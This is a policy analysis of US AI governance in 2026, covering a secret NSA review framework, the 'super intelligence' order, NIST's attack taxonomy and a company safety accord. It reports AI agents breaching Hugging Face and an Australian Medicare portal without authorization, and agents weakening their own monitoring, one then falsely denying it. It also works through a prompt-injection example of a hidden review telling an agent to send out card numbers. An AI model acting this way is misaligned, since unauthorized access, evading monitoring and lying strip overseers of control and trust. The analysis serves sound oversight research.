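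Suppose three banks use AI to scan the same free encryption library, and each reports the same flaw to the library's two volunteer maintainers. The banks also report 40 other flaws, some of which do not exist. A clearinghouse can merge the duplicates, check which flaws are real, and tell the maintainers which to fix first. It can then quickly send the patch to the hospitals and utilities that use the library.

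The White House says Gold Eagle has already begun receiving and ranking flaws. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) noted that the government had not explained how companies would join, who would share what, or how it would protect the information. A list of serious, unpatched flaws would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, a risk the Congressional Research Service raised. The Service also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

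Finding new flaws is only part of defense. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Christopher Covino pointed out that automated attackers will also exploit old flaws, such as weak passwords and outdated software. A colleague, Jam Kraprayoon, doubted that giving a powerful model to a hospital with a tiny security team would do much good unless someone also helped install and run it.

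### The case for secrecy and a narrow scope

The administration has said little publicly about why it is keeping the framework private, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If the test questions leaked, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. The questions might also reveal how the NSA breaks into foreign networks. A published threshold would let a developer adjust a model to score just below it.

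The narrow scope is easier to defend because Mythos had shown that the cyber danger was real and immediate, and the NSA already employs people who can judge it. Cyber skill is also unusually easy to measure, since a tester can run an attack on an isolated computer and see whether it works, while nobody can safely check a recipe for a pathogen that way.

A limited program also gives officials less power to abuse. Before the order, the James Madison Institute argued for voluntary review through CAISI because, it said, any regulatory choke point will eventually be used for political power. That argument supports keeping the program small more than it supports keeping it secret, since abuse is harder to notice when the rules are hidden.

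### Biology, AI research and internal models

Theo Bearman of IAPS said the focus on cyber capabilities was understandable but wanted the designation to also take account of CBRN weapons and automated AI research. A model that automates AI research could help its developer build stronger models faster than anyone can test them. Biden had asked for tests of a similar capability in his 2024 national security memorandum, which has since been rescinded.

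The cyber threshold may still catch most of these models. If Mythos became good at hacking because it was good at software in general, then the models that pass the threshold will often be the most capable ones in other fields too, including AI research. But reviewers who spend 30 days testing for network intrusion may learn nothing about a model's ability in virology, and a specialized biology model that cannot hack would never come to their attention.

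The order also leaves a gap for models that companies use only internally. Joe O'Brien of IAPS observed that developers use their best models internally long before the public sees them, and sometimes never release them. The order partly covers these models, because a company can ask about a model under development. But the 30 days of access depend on a planned release to partners. A company that keeps a model for its own research has no planned release date, although the model can still cause harm.

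In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents. The classified benchmark could show whether a model can break into a company's computers, but not whether it would do so without being asked. Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before they are released. A White House official replied only that work with industry on the framework was continuing.

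### Rules that outsiders cannot check

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology, as Forlini reported. In Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only the companies know them, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Advocates and opponents of regulation both dislike the document, though neither side has read it.

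Secrecy also favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A new company cannot prepare for a review without knowing what reviewers look for. Semafor found that some in the industry worry firms outside the briefing might not volunteer for the same reason.

Bearman proposed letting qualified outside evaluators test the models, partly because government staff may be unable to keep up with the number of releases. The administration could also publish the framework and keep only the benchmark classified. The reasons for classifying the benchmark don't apply to rules about who may see a model, how long a review lasts, or how a company can appeal. CAISI's public reports on American models have been halted, so outsiders have no other federal tests to check the NSA's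 judgment against.

### When a voluntary review becomes compulsory

Government purchasing could turn the review into a requirement without a new law. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal agencies, but Wilson Sonsini warned that agencies often write them into contracts. If CISA told agencies to defend their networks only with models that the NSA had reviewed, a developer could still refuse the review but would lose those agencies as customers. The Pentagon tests that officials discussed in the spring would have worked similarly for state and local governments.

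This is less alarming than a license, because any buyer may ask for tests of what it buys, and a company that doesn't sell to the government could carry on as before. Just Security also expected the courts to stop a permit system that had no plausible statute behind it. But courts take time, and Commerce's letter removed two models from the market the day it arrived. A company with a launch date may accept a "voluntary" request rather than sue and win months later.

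The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the suspension, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework amounted to a licensing system. It worried about hypothetical abuses, such as a president favoring a company in which his family had invested, or giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election. The center did not deny that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wanted Congress to grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also wants a civilian-led federal system. Anthropic had to work out from a letter who could restrict a model and on what grounds. Under either proposal, Congress would decide both.

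## The "super intelligence" order and the company accord of September 2026

President Trump asked Congress for a new legal definition of AI while its members were debating who should be able to restrict a dangerous model. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order renaming the technology "super intelligence". The same day, executives of six companies signed a promise to monitor their own models.

### What agencies must write

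Under Executive Order 14434, the executive branch must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page by Inside the Suits that tracks the change, quotes the sentence in full. The second half is odd because agencies can hardly refuse to acknowledge terms used throughout the statutes they administer. Presumably "applicable" excludes such cases.

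The rule covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants and other issued documents unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). OMB's "high-impact AI" and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework therefore keep their names until someone changes them. Agencies have no deadline for switching, so the White House website broke no rule by still having a page called "Lead the World in AI" three days after the signing.

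Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The White House added that "artificial intelligence", a term the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 research proposal, implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

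For now, SI means whatever the U.S. Code already defines as AI, so no system gained or lost legal status on 29 September. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation defining SI, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. Kratsios does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, but he only had to send it to the president, so he may have met the deadline privately.

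The new definition could matter more than the new name. The current definition covers nearly all software that makes predictions or recommendations. If Kratsios proposed a narrower one, limited to systems that can converse and plan, a law that relies on the definition might no longer cover a program that scores loan applicants. Wiley lists several statutes that Congress might have to amend, including those behind NIST's work on AI standards. The firm expects the proposal to reflect a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it he promoted American SI, opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation, and described American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defense and prosecuting harmful uses.

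### One name, two meanings

"Superintelligence" was already "an existing term of art" before Trump's order, according to Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*. AI developers define it in slightly different ways, but they usually mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order uses "super intelligence" more broadly, to include even a spam filter.

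Six days before the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in the older sense, along with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Anyone who applied the new federal usage to their proposal would think they wanted to ban the whole technology. Any such ban would therefore need its own definition, like the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

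Agencies have applied the order unevenly. On 6 October the Justice Department told its staff to say "super intelligence" in most circumstances, including in court, according to a memo seen by Reuters and reported in CINA Radio's *US Justice Department To Call AI “Super Intelligence” After Trump’s Order* (2026). A government lawyer in a fraud case might now have to describe a defendant's unreliable chatbot to a jury as "super intelligence". Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" two months later, although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

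For companies, the change is mostly a nuisance, since they can handle differences in wording with a glossary. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, described it as a terminology problem for the people who run AI governance programs. Wiley warned that federal wording may diverge from that of state laws and international standards.

The harm to the government's own discussion of catastrophic risk is harder to repair, because officials have lost the usual word for AI that people might be unable to control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and urged leaders not to permit a "handover" of society to it. An official who repeated that warning in federal language would have to specify which kind of super intelligence Wang meant. Trump himself used both senses on 4 December. Giella reported that he said the technology "might be too super" at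 times and called for some care, then praised the new term as more accurate.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems"

NIST soon adopted the new vocabulary. On 9 November it released the draft taxonomy of attacks as an "SI Report" about "SI systems". The draft continues a series that NIST had numbered "AI 100-2", and the first keyword on its web page is still "artificial intelligence". Two of the draft's five authors work at NIST, and the others come from Northeastern University, the voice-software company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute.

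Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Suppose a travel company's AI agent reads hotel reviews and books rooms. Somebody writes a review containing hidden text that tells the agent to send customers' card numbers to an outside address. Under the draft's headings, the attack might look like this:

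- **Type of system:** a language model working as an agent
- **Stage:** after deployment, when the agent reads the review
- **Goal:** to steal private data
- **Capability:** the attacker can post a review but cannot touch the model or its training data
- **Knowledge:** the attacker knows roughly what the agent does and nothing about its internal workings

Each answer narrows the choice of defense. The company could treat reviews as untrusted text, or keep card numbers where the agent cannot read them. If the attacker had instead planted the instruction in the training data, the attack would belong to an earlier stage, and the developer would have to check that data because filtering the reviews would not stop it.

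The main addition this year concerns agents. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately, so that a contract or a later standard can refer to a particular attack. Agents deserve separate treatment because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may spend money or delete files before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot may give a user bad advice. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

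NIST's Generative AI Profile classifies harms, so it counts a leak of patients' records as a privacy risk whether a thief, a bug or a careless nurse caused it. The new draft classifies attacks, so it includes the leak only if an attacker caused it. The attacker's method also doesn't determine how bad the result is. The hidden instruction that steals card numbers could shut down a pump in a different agent. An engineer can therefore use the draft to choose defenses, but would need estimates of likelihood and damage from another source to decide which defense to pay for first.

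The draft also has no obvious place for an agent that breaks a rule on its own, as the water utility's agent did when it found a password and lowered the pressure without an attacker directing it. This limit is reasonable for a document about security. It becomes a problem only if agencies treat a list of attacks as a list of everything that can go wrong with an agent. Federal documents since 2025 have encouraged this by describing most AI dangers as security threats.

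### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence departs from that habit. Its signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with Trump. The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

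1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
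4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they uncover.

Large banks organize their risk controls in a similar way. Suppose that during a test a coding agent logs in to a supplier's server with a password it was never given. Under the first layer, monitoring software should flag the login. Under the second, a separate team asks why the agent could reach the internet at all and whether the software would have caught a subtler intrusion. The auditor independently repeats some of that work. The directors hear from all three groups, so a manager who wants to launch on time cannot easily hide the finding.

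The fourth layer addresses a weakness that became public on the day of the signing. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger but no reliable way to get a decision from anyone above the executives. A board committee could give them a way if its members understand the warnings and are willing to delay a product.

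### The model itself as a source of danger

The first three risks in the accord, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, are the "demonstrable risks" that the Commerce Department assigned to CAISI when it renamed the center in June 2025. The usual fear in each case is that a person will use a model to do harm.

Alignment and unintended access concern what a model does when nobody wants it to do harm. Trump's earlier directives had mostly avoided this subject, although his June 2026 memorandum required "steerable" and "controllable" AI for national security agencies. The accord, which Trump signed, treats the behavior of American companies' own models as a danger. The signing came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had accessed outside systems during tests.

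Monitoring during training is a useful part of the promise because companies that apply the first layer as written will also watch the internal models that the review under Executive Order 14409 can miss.

Of the two additions, unauthorized access is easier to check. An auditor can search logs and count the times a model entered a system without permission. Alignment concerns the goals a model pursues, and there is no agreed way to measure it. A capable model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Two auditors could therefore disagree about the same model's alignment without either making a mistake.

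"Unintended" is also vague. Suppose a user tells an agent to get last year's sales figures "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into a former employee's account. The developer did not intend the break-in, and the user probably didn't either, but the instruction seemed to permit it. A company that wanted a clean record could attribute the break-in to a badly worded request. The accord would be stronger if it required the system owner's authorization, because an auditor can verify that without guessing at anyone's intentions.

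### A promise without a penalty

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports a deadline, a standard for passing an audit or a requirement to share the results outside the company. Like the accord, the FRONTIER Act relies on auditors, but the bill would also require covered companies to report critical safety incidents to the government. Under the accord, an auditor could find that a company's controls do not work, and the directors could accept the risk without telling the public.

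Supporters see the accord as a working alternative to regulation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Huang said that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Their position has some practical merit, because the companies know their models better than any agency does and can revise a shared standard in weeks, while the bills in Congress had been waiting for months.

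Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu described the accord as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, on terms that amounted to pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

The main weakness of self-policing is competition. Suppose one signatory's auditor finds that a model sometimes evades its monitoring, and the repair would take three months. The company bears the whole burden of the delay while its rivals release their products and win its customers. Each company might prefer that all of them wait, but none can count on the others to do so. Four layers of control inside each company cannot remove this structural risk, because every layer is accountable to that same company. A law with penalties would at least place a similar burden on every company.

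The companies' other statements that week show how seriously they take the danger. In a draft prospectus that leaked just before the signing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Securities law punishes companies that hide serious risks from investors, but the accord has no comparable means of enforcement.

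### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced on social media a task force to coordinate the federal effort, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds three more:

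- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of OPM

The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Trump's description of the force's mission begins with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and adds that the force "will protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". The quoted passage names no risk, though protecting people's interests could cover anything from job losses to a model that escapes its developer. The Associated Press account mentions no deadline for a report and no required product. Biden's 2023 order specified what agencies had to write and by when, so outsiders could see which tasks were late, but they have no such way to judge Clayton's group.

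The choice of members suggests what the force may focus on. An intelligence chief and a Pentagon official will probably think first about foreign rivals and cyberattacks. Ferguson's agency enforces the law against deceptive business practices, which might include false claims about a product's safety. Trump also said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, a wider group than the few companies that saw the secret framework in August. None of the members named in the Associated Press story comes from NIST, whose staff have done most of the government's public work on classifying AI risks.

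### Trump's statements from September to November

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On the morning of 29 September, hours before he signed the renaming order, he vowed not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Presenting the accord later that day, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He had not withdrawn the "hoax" remark, but a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to ask for outside audits of alignment.

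In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

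Between mid-September and mid-November, Trump went from dismissing the danger to conceding that some of it needs managing, but his opposition to binding rules changed much less. A supporter could call this consistent, since a person can believe in a risk and still think companies will handle it better than regulators. The condition about China is harder to apply, because almost any safeguard causes some delay, and he did not say how much of a lead he would give up for one. "Bad elements" is also unclear, since it could mean criminals and hostile states or models that act against the people who built them, and those two problems call for different guardrails.

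## The same events sorted under each scheme

The federal schemes are easiest to compare when applied to the same events. Two of the five events used here happened, and both involved AI agents at OpenAI. In the three hypothetical ones, a model helps a novice work toward a biological weapon, a federal system wrongly denies people benefits, and AI automates AI research, which concentrates power in a few firms.

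### Two incidents at OpenAI

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

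*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent did not open anyone's medical records. The breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. The same summer, OpenAI agents tried and failed to get into the US Department of Education's website.

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing old training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It knew of the breaches by mid-August but did not notify Medicare until 10 September, because it wanted to give a full account. The public learned of them on 23 September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had sent its only notice to a generic government inbox.

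In October OpenAI reported two more incidents, this time inside the company, in which agents doing ordinary coding work weakened the monitoring meant to catch misaligned behavior. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation". It did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

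### Five events and twelve schemes

| Scheme | Duty and standing, December 2026 | Help with a biological weapon | Medicare breach | Weakened monitoring | Benefits wrongly denied | Automated research and concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, 2023 | Voluntary | Harm to people | Harm to organizations | None, only advice on being able to intervene | Harm to people | Harm to an ecosystem, loosely |
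| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Report training plans and test results; revoked | CBRN capability | Cyber capability | Evasion of human control | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Generative AI Profile, 2024 | Suggested tests and controls; voluntary | CBRN information or capabilities | Information security | None | Bias or confabulation, if the AI is generative | None |
| Homeland Security guidelines, 2024 | Voluntary | Attack using AI | Design failure | Design failure | Design failure | None |
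| NSM-25, 2024 | Government tests of models; rescinded | Biological weapons | Autonomous malicious behavior | None | None | Models that build dangerous models |
| Budget office rules, 2025 | Test, assess and monitor; binding on agencies | None | None | None | High-impact AI | None |
| CAISI's mandate, 2025 | Voluntary tests | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | None for American models | None | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Compulsory testing; in committee | Use as a weapon, if by an adversary | Loss of control | Loss of control and scheming | Erosion of civil liberties, at most | Erosion of economic competition |
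| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Voluntary access before release | None, unless the unpublished framework adds it | Cyber capability | None | None | None |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Binding on national security agencies | None | Controllability, if such an agency runs the agent | Controllability, if such an agency runs the agent | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Plans, audits and incident reports; in committee | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control, which has no definition | Deception of the developer, if it shows much greater risk | None | None |
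| Company accord, September 2026 | Internal monitoring and audits; voluntary | Biosecurity | Unintended access | Alignment | None | None |

Nine of the twelve schemes have at least a rough category for the biological weapon, but none of them now requires a developer to test for the danger or report it. Executive Order 14110 has been revoked, and the NSA's review under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber skill. The novice would face prosecution because making a biological weapon is a crime regardless of the tools used.

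The Medicare breach fits the cyber categories if officials look only at the damage. Most of those categories describe either a model's skill or an attack that a person plans, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned this one. The accord comes closest to describing the breach because, as Mascellino reports, it refers to models that access technical systems "in unintended ways", which is almost exactly what happened in June. The signing took place within about a day of OpenAI's apology.

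Under the FRONTIER Act, the first dispute would be over whether OpenAI had lost control. If it had, the reporting deadline would also matter. The June draft behind the bill gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell Medicare after learning of the breach. But the bill would send the report to the American government, not to the Australian agency whose files the agent had opened.

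Criminal law doesn't fill the gap. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026, in AGORA), Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That wording implies a person who wants to get in. The main federal law on computer fraud, one of the statutes the order cites, generally requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against engineers who had assigned a research task.

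The clause on evading human control in Biden's order was the best match for the weakened monitoring, particularly because one agent denied what it had done. But that order is no longer in force, and its interim list of test results never included evasion. NIST's April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile would also have covered the incident, but NIST later deleted deceptive behavior from the text. Among current documents, the accord again fits best, because its second layer is a team that checks whether monitoring works as intended, which would include looking for problems like the one OpenAI's agents caused.

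In contrast to the biological case, few schemes cover a wrongful denial of benefits well, but the budget office's rules are binding as long as the agency accepts that the AI's output was a principal basis for the denial. The agency's duties are the same whether the system wrongly rejects one person or 10,000.

The last event has two parts, and the schemes treat them separately. Biden's 2024 memorandum called for tests of whether a model could build other dangerous models, but nobody is now required to run them. Concentrated economic power appears only in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as an erosion of competition. Even if every signatory of the accord carried out all four layers perfectly, a few firms could still pull ahead of everyone else. Antitrust law applies to AI companies, but a firm that wins by doing its own research faster usually hasn't broken it.

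### Counting what federal documents cover

Five events are a small sample, and a different five could make the schemes look more complete. Researchers at MIT and at Georgetown's CSET have tried a broader test by counting the risks that appear in the AGORA database.

The pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 950 documents. According to CSET's summary, the researchers first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the rest. By April 2026 the collection had grown to more than 1,000 documents, most of them from the US federal government.

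*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 federal documents in that collection, dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, the model scored a document as not mentioning the risk, mentioning it briefly, or describing measures against it in detail, which usually meant at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
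|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 (49 percent) | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race to release unsafe systems | 251 (37 percent) | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18 percent) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13 percent) | 37 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9 percent) | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 (6 percent) | 10 |
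| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5 percent) | 7 |
| Power centralization | 21 (3 percent) | 1 |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 (1 percent) | 1 |

Security flaws appear in almost nine times as many documents as misaligned goals do. Only one document has detailed measures on the centralization of power. More than a third of the documents mention competitive dynamics, which is surprising for a structural risk. Federal documents often discuss competition with China, and the model may have counted some of those passages, though the scoring rules required a document to treat the race itself as a risk. Fewer than one in six of the documents that mention competitive dynamics describe detailed measures on it.

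The figures are rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used governance language, so some counts may be too high. The initiative also withdrew one headline result in its *AI Governance Map* because the model had misapplied the category "governance failure", which had ranked among the most covered risks. Hung and colleagues' table swaps the definitions of two risks, so the count for weapons and cyberattacks could be either 112 documents or 160.

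Counting also gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and the set includes proposals that never became law. The set omits general laws on banking, medicine or competition that govern AI without mentioning it, and it ends before the orders, bills and incidents of 2026. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 332 and 38.

Experts may still consider a risk serious when the documents don't mention it. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that in a survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries, respondents gave 18 of the same 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

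*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller exercise posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Eleven kinds of risk scored close to zero across all the instruments, including monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals. The scale is crude, as the post notes, but the result is consistent with the larger count.

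### Why these risks lack a category

Some gaps follow from who wrote the document. The budget office instructs agencies, so it has no reason to classify the market power of AI companies, and Homeland Security writes for people who run power plants. Hung and colleagues likewise found that coverage tends to be thin where nobody is clearly responsible for a harm. An agency's role does not explain NIST's omissions, since its guidance is for every sector. Officials also decide what an agency's role includes. Biden had assigned tests of autonomy to the AI Safety Institute, and seven months later the Commerce Department renamed the institute and published a list of subjects that did not include autonomy.

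Difficulty of measurement is a good explanation in the case of structural risk, because no laboratory test will show how much power five companies will hold in 2030. It is a weaker explanation in the case of loss of control, since an auditor can count unauthorized logins, and ABC News reports that OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

Other lawmakers have addressed loss of control without perfect measurements. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. Federal officials have also accepted other categories they could barely measure. The agencies that assessed infrastructure in 2024 listed dozens of risks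 without giving likelihoods, and Trump wrote ideological bias into federal purchasing rules even though a developer's intent is very hard to test. Poor measurement can justify omitting a numerical threshold, but listing a risk as a category requires much less precision.

In July 2024, NIST and NTIA both set speculative dangers aside, citing limited evidence. That was a reasonable way to treat the risks of AI agents at the time, but not the risk of sycophancy.

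To some extent, categories did follow once the evidence arrived, as they should have if evidence was the obstacle. Deception of a developer entered the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and unintended access entered the accord in September. It is too early to fault Congress for not passing a statute, since Hung and colleagues found enacted measures that took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. An executive order can come much faster, yet the review framework that the White House finished after the Hugging Face attack reportedly had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

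The evidence is also incomplete. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only "weak plausibility" for most of the components of a loss of control. The Medicare breach is compatible with that finding. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any moment in June, so people had not lost the power to shut it down, but they didn't know until August that there was anything to stop. The review recommends more research and clearer concepts, which would reduce the risk of both overreacting and doing nothing.

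Opposition from one White House cannot account for the whole pattern. Politics explains some of the changes after January 2025, such as Commerce's omission of autonomy, which was no harder to test than the subjects Commerce kept. But NIST removed misalignment from its profile during the Biden administration, and Hawley, a Republican, put loss of control first in his bill.

Structural risk also poses a political problem that predates this administration. Hung and colleagues describe harms such as inequality and concentrated power as questions of values and distribution, on which the people affected rarely agree. An agency can ask a company to fix a security flaw without taking a position on how wealth should be distributed.

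Thin evidence best explains why loss of control is missing from the 2024 documents, and political priorities best explain why it is missing from CAISI's 2025 mandate. For structural risk, limited mandates and the difficulty of measuring it matter more, so better evidence alone would probably not lead the government to create a category for it.

### Whether security categories are enough

A defender of the existing lists could argue that a misbehaving model needs no category of its own. Medicare's staff had to fix the same vulnerability and check the same files whether a criminal or an AI agent had broken in. A model also needs hacking skill to break in, so a cyber benchmark identifies the models capable of it.

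OpenAI's repairs support this argument. The company cut off live internet access in its research environments and gave agents stored copies of web pages instead, which works regardless of an agent's reasons. Smalley and Greig quote Aviv Nahum, co-founder of Above Security, who drew "a very traditional security lesson in a new context", that the thing you are trying to contain should not be responsible for containing itself.

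The argument is strong on containment and cleanup but much weaker on testing. A tester who expects an outside attacker will hide instructions in a web page or send the model a malicious request. Neither would have exposed the problem here, because the instructions were innocent in both incidents. The test MIRI had proposed to NIST, which checks whether a model gets around safeguards on its own, would have fit better.

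The two kinds of test also need very different amounts of work. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a server. How often it does so unprompted is a question of frequency, and the behavior may be rare. Take an agent that crosses a line once in 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* trials is:

1 − (0.9999)^*n*

If a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a security test with 100 trials has about a 1 percent chance of catching a failure, and it takes about 30,000 trials to raise that chance to 95 percent. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day would have about 100 failures daily. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could pass a careful security test and still cause regular incidents.

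Rosen and O'Brien quote Theo Bearman in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. Bearman wanted government evaluators to study models' "propensities" as well as their capabilities and safeguards. He warned that outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them.

The security concept of an insider threat fits better than that of an outside attacker. Companies already deal with employees who switch off an alarm because it gets in the way of a job, and they limit the problem by restricting what each employee can change. The same restriction would help with agents. In September, OpenAI assured Australians that its current monitoring would have caught the June activity and alerted staff. Within ten days, it discovered that agents had weakened some of its internal monitoring, though not necessarily the same system.

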